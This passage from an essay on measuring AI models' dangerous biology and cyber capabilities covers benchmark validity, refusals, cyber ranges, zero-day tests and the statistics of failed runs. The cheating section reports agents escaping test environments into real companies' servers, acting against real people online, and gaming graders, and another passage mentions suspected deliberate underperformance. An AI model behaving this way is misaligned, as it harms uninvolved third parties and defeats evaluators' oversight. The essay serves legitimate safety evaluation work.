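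Results on the other tests are similar. Opus 4.6 beat the human baseline on all four parts of LAB-Bench. The older Claude Sonnet 4 came close to the baseline on three parts but fell well short on reading figures. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on World Class Bio and beat every expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests.

Refusals can change a score by more than the gap between one model and the next. GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI's model for biologists, uses the same network as GPT-6 Astra with no further training, but refuses fewer questions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) gives both models' results on a test of hazardous knowledge that OpenAI made with Gryphon Scientific. Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3%, while Rosalind refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%. Because the network is the same, the 15-point gap reflects only what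 each version will answer.

OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, in case safety training made the model refuse questions it could have answered. Rosalind scored 85.0% this way, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. SecureBio leaves out refused questions, which can inflate a model's score. This may have happened with Claude Opus 4, which refused over half of the molecular biology test and beat GPT-5.5 on the rest.

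Small changes in how a test is set up can affect a model's score even without refusals. According to Infobae, OpenAI lowered Astra's published score on World Class Bio from 61.6% to 59.2% in October because Astra had been able to search the web and the models it was compared with had not. Both figures are well below GPT-5.6 Sol's 68%, although Astra is newer and stronger on most tests. Either Astra is worse than Sol at this kind of rare knowledge, or its refusals and the test conditions lowered its score.

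### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the same problem. Nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly, so a test of either has no perfect standard to compare it with. In a 1955 paper on construct validity, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that a tester has to use a theory of the trait to predict how scores should relate to things people can observe, and then check those predictions.

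In 1989 Samuel Messick argued that validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from scores, and of the actions they take on them, more than of the test itself. He described two main flaws a test can have, which are leaving out part of the ability and letting something irrelevant, such as reading speed, affect the scores. On this view, the virology test might be valid for tracking what models know about virology but not for predicting an epidemic. Michael Kane proposed in 1992 that testers write out the argument from score to conclusion as a chain of inferences and look for evidence for each one, since the conclusion can be no stronger than the weakest inference.

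AI researchers have taken up these ideas fairly recently. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, warns that weak links between a test's tasks and the ability it is meant to measure lead to unsupported claims and misdirected policy. It includes a checklist for test designers.

Kalaitzidis (2026) argues in *The Evaluation Trap* that researchers too readily assume that success on a benchmark means a model has the broader ability, and then build models to suit the benchmark. He proposes deriving the test from the claim. The designer states the ability, works out what it would require of a system, and then checks whether a system without the ability could still pass, which would mean the test measures only a proxy.

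This standard is partly too strict for dangerous capabilities. Kalaitzidis wants a test to detect the mechanism behind the ability, but a memorised answer may be enough for an attacker, just as Kevin's memorised vases were enough for the auctioneer. Kalaitzidis demonstrates his procedure on a proposal for machines that learn by themselves, so its value for tests of hazardous biology is still unproven.

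The argument based on the virology test has three steps. The first is that the score reflects the skill that the questions test, the second is that this skill carries over to a working laboratory, and the third is that skill in the laboratory would contribute to harm.

### From the score to the skill tested

A model could score well because its training data contained the questions. SecureBio tried to prevent this by writing questions that people can't find on the internet. If only the virology questions had leaked, a model should score high on virology without scoring similarly on SecureBio's other tests. GPT-5.5 was at or near the top on all four tests, which is some evidence against a virology-only leak, but not against a leak of all four.

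Guessing adds very little to the score. If a virology question has five statements, there are 32 ways to accept or reject them, so a blind guess succeeds about 3% of the time, compared with 25% on a four-option question.

This format also makes the experts look worse than they are. Suppose a test-taker judges each of five statements correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole question right is then *q*^5, so the experts' score of 22.1% corresponds to a *q* of about 74%, and GPT-5.5's score of 52% to about 88%. On these assumptions, GPT-5.5 gets more than twice as many questions right as the experts but judges individual statements correctly only about 1.2 times as often. It still makes about half as many mistakes per statement. The true figures will differ because real questions vary in length and errors on the same question tend to occur together.

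The answer key may also contain errors. Ho and Berg note that the questions are so specialised that they reach the limits of what experts agree on, so the highest achievable score is probably below 100%. In 2025 Anthropic described the test as saturated because its models had passed the expert baseline. Ho and Berg thought this was a mistake, because the best score at the time was 43.8% and they found it implausible that faulty questions would stop models at around 50%. Later models have scored 52% and above, which supports their view.

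SecureBio matched questions to each virologist's sub-area, because a comparison with experts would be misleading if they had answered questions outside their specialty. But with matching, each expert answers only part of the test, and a score on a few questions can be far off by chance. On World Class Bio, the one expert GPT-5.5 did not beat had answered only two questions in their field. A group of virologists who could consult one another would be harder to beat than any of them alone, and would be closer to how laboratories work.

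The evidence generally supports the claim that the leading models can answer hard written questions about practical virology better than individual specialists can.

### From written answers to laboratory work

Virologists learn some skills with their hands, and written questions can't test those skills. Ho and Berg call this somatic tacit knowledge and report that people who doubt that AI adds much biological risk often cite it. Ho and Berg suspect these sceptics overstate its importance, because virologists who discuss the risks of synthetic viruses treat it as one obstacle among several. Other tacit knowledge can be put into words or shown in a picture, and the virology test covers some of it.

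Whoever writes a test question has also done some of the work in advance by noticing that something went wrong, picking out the relevant details, and making sure that there is an answer. Someone looking at a failed cell culture has to decide what to tell the model, and if she leaves out the detail that matters, the model may give confident but wrong advice. Kalaitzidis describes this as replacing an ill-structured problem with a well-structured one. A model that does well on the test may therefore fail on real problems that don't resemble it.

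There is some direct evidence that written skill carries over to laboratory work. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk by a member of SecureBio's AI team, reports that the team has confirmed in real laboratories that AI-written protocols work. This is much better evidence than another high test score, because the result of an experiment doesn't depend on an answer key. But a protocol that works for trained staff may not work for a beginner, and testing that requires the kind of laboratory trial covered in a later section.

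Long conversations with a model can also reveal faults that separate questions would miss. When SecureBio's scientists questioned GPT-5.5 about published research, it misread one paper and kept defending its reading until the scientists, who knew the field well enough to spot the error, pointed it out.

### From laboratory skill to harm

Even a model that gave excellent laboratory advice would add to the danger only where it supplied something an attacker lacked. Anthropic says it can't translate its test scores into an estimate of real help because it doesn't know how skilled the attackers would be, experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters, and the real tasks are too dangerous to test, so it has to use proxies. Its threat model also involves a complex project lasting months, which no written test comes close to reproducing.

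An attacker would also need a laboratory. Ho and Berg cite virologists who say that well-equipped laboratories are expensive and hard to acquire without attracting notice. Ho and Berg add that quite a few people already have access to one, so this obstacle would stop only some attackers.

Questions closer to what an attacker would want to know make a test more relevant, but they can also make the capability harder to measure, because models may refuse to answer. The virology test leaves out overtly hazardous material. SecureBio's test on dangerous human pathogens comes closer to what an attacker would want to know, but Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. GPT-5.5, which SecureBio tested with OpenAI's content filters off, refused almost none.

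Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 39.7% on the virology test, nearly twice the expert average. Anthropic still keeps it among the models that need only its basic safeguards, because it judges that their limited capabilities make a catastrophe unlikely. If Anthropic is right, a model can beat experts on this test without being dangerous. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, say that SecureBio itself has been building tests of not only whether a model knows biology but also whether it "meaningfully expand[s] harmful biological capabilities".

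### What a low score can rule out

Ho and Berg argue that a poor score on these tests is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous. A model that can't answer basic questions about growing a virus probably can't guide a beginner through the whole process.

Suppose, for illustration, that 98% of models able to give a novice serious help would pass a certain test, and that 20% of models unable to do so would pass it too. An unable model is then 40 times as likely to fail as an able one (80% against 2%), but an able model is only about 5 times as likely to pass as an unable one (98% against 20%). A failed test can therefore give a developer a lot of reassurance, even though a pass is only weak evidence that the model could give that help.

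A low score can rule out a dangerous capability only if the dangerous task requires the skill tested and the test is no harder than the task. The user must also be unable to supply the missing skill, so a low score is weaker evidence of what an expert could do with the model. Finally, the model must be doing its best, which a later section discusses. When thezvi reviewed GPT-6.2, whose scores on some biology tests had fallen slightly, he raised the possibility that it was underperforming on purpose.

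A written test stops providing reassurance once models saturate it. Models get better at answering written questions whether or not they become able to help with an attack, so a growing share of the models that can't help will pass. If that share reached 98% in the example, both kinds of model would be equally likely to pass, and the result would give no evidence of which kind a model is.

A test stops being useful for ruling out a dangerous capability well before scores reach 100%. Every recent Claude model scores above the expert baseline on the virology test, and no one has shown that models scoring below some higher threshold are safe. The test can still distinguish a model that scores 48% from one that scores 57%, so it remains useful for tracking trends. SecureBio now publishes a dashboard of its tests covering nine companies' models over more than three years, partly to detect when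 a test saturates.

Low scores on harder tests don't show that a model can't help novices. LatchBio has built a test with 111 problems about what biological molecules and organisms do. Pass rates across 22 combinations of model and scaffold ranged from 25.4% to 50.3%, excluding refusals. But a model could fail most of these problems and still explain a standard technique well to a beginner, who doesn't need help with research questions that hard.

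Difficult tests are more useful for a higher threshold, such as Anthropic's CB-2, which concerns help that could replace rare experts. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic's assessment now concentrates on CB-2 because the company already treats several Claude models as having reached CB-1. The review found no automated test for CB-2 newer than one Anthropic introduced in May 2026, and it urges the company to develop more with outside help. Without new tests, the existing ones will saturate too, and Anthropic will have no automated way to rule out that a model has reached CB-2.

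For the lower threshold, Anthropic put the burden of proof on the claim that a model didn't need stronger safeguards. It applied them to Claude Opus 4 when it could no longer confidently rule out the need for them, and it has since required them for every model of similar or greater general ability. According to *Section 2*, its current policy also puts less weight on pass-or-fail thresholds.

Written and simulated tests can still help clear weaker models. On the long-form task where Opus 4.6 scored 0.912, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.635, well below the 0.8 threshold. On the other task, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76, the highest among models with only basic safeguards. That is a narrow margin for a safety decision, and a modest improvement in the next small model would erase it.

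## Cyber tasks that the model carries out itself

Evaluators can test a model's cyber abilities directly by giving it a computer to attack and seeing whether it gets in. In biology, a high score on a test leaves it uncertain whether the model's answers would work in a laboratory. Cyber tests still leave some doubt, because they vary greatly in how closely the target resembles what a real attacker would face.

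The easiest tests to run are puzzles, each built around a single weakness. In harder tests, the model receives a real, published flaw and has to write a working exploit for it. In simulated networks, the model has to carry out dozens of steps in sequence. The most realistic tests use current, well-defended software with no known flaws to give the model. These tests are slow and expensive, so they produce the fewest results, and a claim about a model's hacking ability may rest on ten attempts or even just two.

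### Puzzle challenges

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the tester hides a short piece of text, the "flag", inside a vulnerable system, and the model succeeds if it retrieves the text. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level challenges set by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at that level.

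A success of this kind shows that the model has a particular skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code, and can use it without help. It is weak evidence that the model could find something to attack, because every puzzle has a solution, while someone probing a real program may spend a month and find nothing. The puzzles also have no defenders to avoid, and the model doesn't have to do anything more once it has the flag.

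AISI uses puzzles like these to estimate time horizons, as METR does for software tasks, but at 80% reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes of an expert's time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the leading models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was every 4.7 months. The horizon grows almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

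It is hard to say by how much, because AISI has too few difficult tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. AISI limited both models to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per task so that it could compare them with older models. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon, so its published figures understate what they could do with more tokens. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

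### Known flaws and contamination

ExploitBench, the test on which GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, consists of 41 published flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. According to OpenAI, the model receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, and has to turn the flaw into a working attack. The model doesn't have to find the flaw, and V8 by itself lacks a full browser's other layers of protection.

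A model can also score 100% while failing many of its attempts. It can earn partial credit for 16 milestones, and it gets full credit for a flaw if any one of five attempts ends with the model running its own code on the target. Suppose each attempt at each flaw had the same 56% chance of success, independently of the others. All five attempts at a flaw would then fail only 1.6% of the time, and the model would have about an even chance of a perfect score on all 41 flaws.

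The contamination that OpenAI warned of is a more serious problem, since published flaws come with write-ups and sometimes with finished exploits. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw, built an attack on that one, and took control of the program. This result would be useful to a criminal whose target had neither fix installed, but it doesn't show that Astra can work out an attack on a flaw it has never seen.

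OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI says this version contains 20 serious flaws, again in V8, and that Astra took control much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far fewer tokens. Astra can't have memorised exploits for these flaws from its training data. Its general familiarity with V8 would still have helped, but that is a legitimate part of the skill, and human exploit developers depend on it too. Testing on flaws published after the cutoff works only if the model also can't look up the answers during the test. The current version of ExploitGym, a larger set of 869 known flaws, keeps the model offline throughout to make it harder for the model to cheat or escape from the test.

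Test designers can also avoid contamination by writing the target software themselves. SRE-Bench has 262 tasks built from 19 private programs, and the model must figure out how each program works without seeing its source code. With four tries at each task, Astra solved 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%. Because many tasks share a program, they provide less independent evidence than tasks from 262 separate programs would, but the 30-point gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

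### Simulated networks

An attacker who wants to take over an organisation has to move from machine to machine, collecting passwords and permissions. Evaluators test whether a model can do this on a cyber range, a simulated network. AISI has experts build its ranges so that each weakness leads to the next, and the model starts as if it had just gained access.

One of these ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also finished a second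 range, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had got stuck in that range's office systems.

dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the recent gains are not limited to one family of models. That conclusion doesn't depend on exact success rates. Models from two developers have each finished a range that no model could finish before April.

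The early ranges had no defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported this as a finding that the model "can't reliably execute" attacks on hardened networks, although AISI had not tested it on such networks.

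AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the American security company SpecterOps helped build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software on each machine that monitors for attacks. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route for the attacker to find, so a model could solve it only by finding a weakness that the designers had missed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* says that AISI spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

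AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the Zero Energy cyber range in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The models had a goal, a machine to attack from and no login details, and nobody helped them. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50. GPT-6 Astra typically took 42.6 hours and $429. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says these were versions with their safeguards turned off, so the figures don't describe what an ordinary customer could do.

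The result is much stronger evidence than the April one, but the network was easier to attack than AISI intended. A mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into an outward-facing machine. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI calling this "a position of assumed compromise". The success is therefore much stronger evidence of what the models can do once they are partly inside a network than of their ability to get in. AISI plans to correct the error and test the two starting positions separately.

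The range was also not fully "hardened". AISI had to turn off an important Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment that accumulates in a real company. Some of these differences made the range easier to attack than a real network, but others probably made it harder, because old equipment and careless users usually help the attacker.

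The biggest omission is a security team. Zero Energy's protective software ran automatically, but no person or AI system was there to investigate an alarm and shut the intruder out. A model that can take over a network in 15 hours may be stopped before then if someone is watching. Irregular's tests suggest that Astra may also be weak at stealth. On Irregular's short challenges, its average success rate was 100% for both finding and exploiting flaws and simulated network attacks, but 52% for evasion.

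Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as saying that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves. This judgement relies on what the NCSC knows about ordinary companies' security as well as on the test, and it is plausible because many real networks are less secure than Zero Energy.

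### What ten attempts can show

Ten attempts are too few to pin down a success rate. A model that finishes a range 3 times out of 10 might, over thousands of attempts, finish 20% of the time or 50%. An exact 95% interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. At a true rate of about 7%, a model would succeed three or more times in only 2.5% of ten-attempt tests. At about 65%, it would succeed three times or fewer in only 2.5% of them. So the interval for 3 out of 10 runs from 7% to 65%. AISI's counts give the following intervals:

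| Model | Range | Completed attempts that succeeded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

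The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones overlap a great deal. If the versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, luck alone would produce a gap of three or more about 37% of the time. The rise from three successes to six is therefore poor evidence of improvement. AISI cites the newer version's results to argue that ability can jump without a new model release. That argument is better supported by the newer version's three completions of Cooling Tower, which the earlier version could not finish.

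An attacker who succeeds in 30% of attempts has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7^10) of at least one success in ten attempts. This assumes that 30% is the true success rate. If the true rate were at the bottom of the interval, the chance would be only about 50%. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, which is reasonable only on a cyber range where no one responds to alarms.

Irregular's tests of long attacks also show a gap between succeeding once and succeeding reliably. Astra solved 9 of 10 scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 6 of the 10 at least once and averaged 27%. A developer could truthfully say either that Astra can carry out 90% of the scenarios or that it fails about 40% of the time.

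GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record doesn't quite rule out a model that fails one run in four, because a model with a true success rate of 74% would solve Zero Energy 12 times in a row 2.5% of the time. A larger uncertainty is that all 23 successes were on the same network. If the router error made the range easy, it did so all 23 times. The intervals therefore apply only to further attempts on Zero Energy, not to the share of other networks the models would break into. One attempt on each of 23 different networks would be much better evidence of that share.

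### Unknown flaws in real software

A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't know about. An exploit for one is strong evidence of ability because the model can't have memorised it, and nobody told the model where to look. Luck is also a poor explanation, since a random attempt has almost no chance of producing a working attack on a modern browser. The tester can check the exploit without an answer key by running it, and the makers can confirm that the flaw was new.

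While working on the rebuilt set of 20 V8 flaws, Astra discovered two other flaws that were previously unknown (zero-days) and used them in its attacks, though the test didn't require it to find any. These two discoveries are better evidence about whether Astra depends on memory than its 100% score on the original set.

OpenAI's experts also gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find a way to attack the browser by itself. After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser, a version almost nobody runs, lacked some of the protections in the official release. They did not yet know whether Astra could attack the official release, so they told it to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours.

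In the operating-system test, Astra found several unknown flaws and used one to gain full control of a hardened system, all in less than 12 hours. It started with an ordinary user's access, so it completed only the later part of an attack. An outsider would first have to gain that access.

These are the most realistic tests OpenAI describes, and they justify saying that Astra can sometimes break hardened software without human ideas. They don't show how often, because success on two chosen targets is weak evidence about other targets, particularly programs whose source code is secret. Astra also had far more computing power than most criminals would pay for to attack one target, though an intelligence agency could afford it.

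Two larger sets of tests provide better estimates of the success rate. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench has 22 targets, and all but one of the flaws in them were unknown. Astra broke 10 of the 22 (95% interval 24–68%), while GPT-5.6 Sol broke one (0.1–23%). The intervals don't overlap, so this improvement is much better established than the one between the two versions of Mythos Preview. Astra broke four of the five runtimes (the software that executes other programs), but only five of the 14 programs that read files. OpenAI doesn't rely on any of this software as its only protection, so these targets are probably easier to break than a hardened browser.

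Irregular's test of real software and hardware is larger, with 226 challenges. Astra solved 86 of them (38%), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, including one that would let someone without an account read and change data in a widely used system. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, but an attacker who doesn't care which system he breaks into could do a lot of damage with the 86 that Astra solved.

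### Cheating and the success criterion

All of these counts depend on what the tester accepts as a success. Astra took control of the program by exploiting a different V8 flaw from the intended one, which ExploitBench counts as a success. ExploitGym would have counted the same run as a failure, because its stricter rule requires the model to retrieve the flag by running its own code on the target and an AI judge to confirm that it used the intended flaw. ExploitBench's criterion suits the claim that a model can take over a given program, and ExploitGym's the claim that it can exploit a given flaw.

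Graders also make mistakes. SEC-bench Pro tests whether models can find flaws in browser components, and it has a public grader meant to check that the model found the right one. OpenAI concluded that the grader often couldn't identify the cause of a flaw accurately enough, which limited how high models could score. OpenAI added a second AI system to investigate the cause and reported the problem to the test's maintainer. Scores from before and after such a change are not comparable, even for the same model.

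Sometimes a model attacks the test instead of doing the task. It might look for the flag in the scoring system or leave the test environment. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be working on ExploitGym. In 10 of 122 runs of one of its own challenges, AISI found that an agent had acted against real people or organisations on the live internet.

A tester can count a cheating run as a failure, leave it out, or count it as a success. Suppose a model attempts a task 20 times, with eight honest successes, four honest failures and eight runs in which it gets the flag by cheating. Its success rate is 40% if the cheating runs count as failures, 67% if they are left out, and 80% if they count as successes. By the 50% success threshold used for a 50% time horizon, the task is too hard for the model under the first rule but not under the other two.

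How evaluators score cheating can greatly change a published result. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring. In 40-hour weeks, the tasks Sol is estimated to complete half the time would take a skilled person a day and a half at the lowest figure and nearly seven weeks or more at the highest. METR's tasks are mostly general software work, but a cyber test with as much cheating would have the same problem.

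None of the three rules is right for every purpose. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model could not do the task honestly, but it may have cheated because that was quicker. Leaving those runs out is fair only if the model cheats as often on easy tasks as on hard ones. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, the tester discards the hardest cases and the score rises, as can happen when a biology tester leaves out refused questions. Counting cheating as success makes sense only if a real attacker could take the same shortcut, which rules out shortcuts such as reading a flag left in the scoring system, since a bank's network has nothing equivalent.

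Cyber tests are also harder to interpret because some kinds of cheating are hacking. A model shows very little by reading an answer file left in its working folder. But if it breaks out of a secure test environment and into another company's servers, it has attacked real systems whose owners were not expecting it, even though it has failed the exercise. Scoring that run as a zero would be accurate for ExploitGym but badly misleading about what the model can do.

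## What a failed test shows

One verified success, such as GPT-6 Astra's attack on a hardened browser, shows that a task is possible for a model. A failure shows much less, because the tester may have supplied the wrong tools, stopped the run too early or had bad luck.

Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Evaluation* that if a model once gives someone usable help with a chemical weapon, that may be reason enough to restrict access, even if nobody knows how often it would do so. They add that finding no such case in a finite set of tests is not evidence that there are none, unless the tester can justify which situations she sampled and how.

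It is harder to show that a model can't do something than to show that it can. If having a capability means succeeding reliably under some set of conditions, a tester can show that a model has it by finding one such set. To show that the model lacks it, she has to rule out every prompt, tool and budget that a determined user might try. She can't test them all, so a negative claim is never certain. It can still be well supported if the test was fair, she tried hard enough to get the model to succeed, and she ran the test enough times.

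### How much a run of failures rules out

Suppose a model fails all of *n* independent attempts at a task. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of that happening is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the rate at which this chance is exactly 5%, since any higher rate would make so many failures in a row even less likely:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. (The intervals given earlier for cyber tests left 2.5% at each end. With no successes there is only an upper limit to find, so the whole 5% goes there.)

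A model that fails all 100 attempts at a task could still have a success rate as high as 3%. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.97^50, or about 78%. An attacker who can make 50 attempts might therefore have a good chance of succeeding with a model that never succeeded in testing.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance of at least one success in 50 attempts at that rate |
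|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 95% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 78% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

To be confident that an attacker has less than a 5% chance of succeeding, a tester needs about 58 failed runs for each attempt the attacker can make. If the attacker can make 50 attempts, the tester needs about 2,900 failed runs. AISI gave each model about ten attempts at its simulated networks, so a model that failed every time might still succeed one time in four.

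These limits are worst cases. A model that fails 100 times probably has a success rate well below 3%, and the rate may be zero. A tester who has other reasons to think the model can't do the task doesn't have to assume the rate is as high as the limit.

The formula also assumes that every run has the same chance of success. If the 100 runs are ten attempts at each of ten tasks, the 3% limit applies to the average over the ten tasks. For any one task, the tester has only ten failures, so the limit is 26%.

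The problem is more serious when all the runs fail for the same reason. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished The Last Ones, its simulated company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. If AISI had run the newer version of Mythos Preview 100 times with 10 million tokens each, it would probably have seen 100 failures, and the formula would have put the success rate at 3% or less. With a larger budget, that version finished the network in 6 of 10 attempts. The formula gives an upper limit on the success rate only for the conditions tested, however many runs there are.

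### Getting a model's best performance

Elicitation is a tester's effort to get a model's best performance. She can change the instructions, tools, scaffold, token budget and number of attempts, and can also train the model further.

A model may do badly on a vague request and well on one that explains what counts as success or tells it to check its work. The person writing the instructions needs to know the subject. When Anthropic had science fellows try to develop dangerous designs with Claude Mythos 5.1, the fellows found that they had to use their own expertise to phrase questions that got useful answers. Testers with less expertise might have concluded that the model knew less.

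The right tools can even change which of two models scores higher. In one of Anthropic's tests, models predict which altered versions of a harmless virus's outer shell will assemble correctly. Mythos 5.1 scored highest when the models had neither an existing protein model nor training data, but slightly below the older Claude Opus 5 when the models could train on data about a related shell.

The scaffold determines what happens when a task produces more text than the model can take in at once. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) had the model summarise its earlier work whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, which let it continue for millions of tokens. If the scaffold had stopped at the limit instead, the tester would have recorded a failure.

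McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, also measured how much models gain from larger token budgets and repeated submissions. They gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far more tokens than published tests usually allow. Each model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was correct. They used the same simple methods for every test, so they regard the gains as a lower bound on what better elicitation could achieve. The table gives the average gains in percentage points.

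| Test | Usual published budget, in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
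| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two gains come from the same runs and overlap, so they can't be added together. The FrontierMath figures are also imprecise because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 problems, and the gain from a larger budget varied widely between models.

Larger budgets added little on the two software tests because published evaluations already allow millions of tokens. When AISI compared budgets of 1 million and 10 million tokens on those tests, performance rose by about 25%. On HealthBench, more tokens made almost no difference even though the usual budget is tiny.

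Token budgets matter a great deal in cybersecurity, as AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* had already found in work with Irregular. In AISI's later study, models solved about 8% of its puzzle-style tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens, and some took as many as 50 million. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's 80% time horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the strongest models, it went from about 2 hours to 14. (The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation beyond AISI's longest puzzle.)

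A small token budget affects the longest tasks most. AISI found that if one task takes a skilled person ten times as long as another, a model needs about five to ten times as many tokens for it. So when a model fails a long task on a fixed budget, the tester can't easily tell whether it lacked the ability or ran out of tokens.

A budget that was large enough for last year's models may be too small for this year's. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested stopped improving early, while newer ones generally kept improving as the budget grew. AISI found that, across the past year's leading models, time horizons rose about 60% more steeply with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A test with a small budget can therefore miss some of the progress from one model to the next. Newer models also do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of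 tasks, so a failure by the newest model doesn't show that an older one would fail too.

More attempts help most when the model can find out whether an answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions added 25.2 points when they told the model whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 when they didn't. Even the smaller gain partly depends on someone being able to recognise the right answer, because one correct submission was enough to count as a success. When the researchers scored only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of the tests.

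Exploit developers find out whether an attempt worked far sooner than laboratory workers do. A cyber test that allows only one submission could therefore badly understate the danger. A biology test that immediately reports whether each answer is correct could overstate how well the model would do in a laboratory.

A tester can also split the budget between several attempts instead of using it all on one long one. McFadyen and colleagues found that this worked best on tests made up of questions and worst on tasks where the model works on a computer and each action changes what it faces next. Twenty short attempts at a network attack may all end before the stage that one long attempt would have reached.

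Further training can make a model better at a task, remove its refusals, or both. McFadyen and colleagues did not further train the models they tested, so their figures don't include any gains from doing so. Outside testers can rarely do this training, because they usually have access to a model only through the developer's service.

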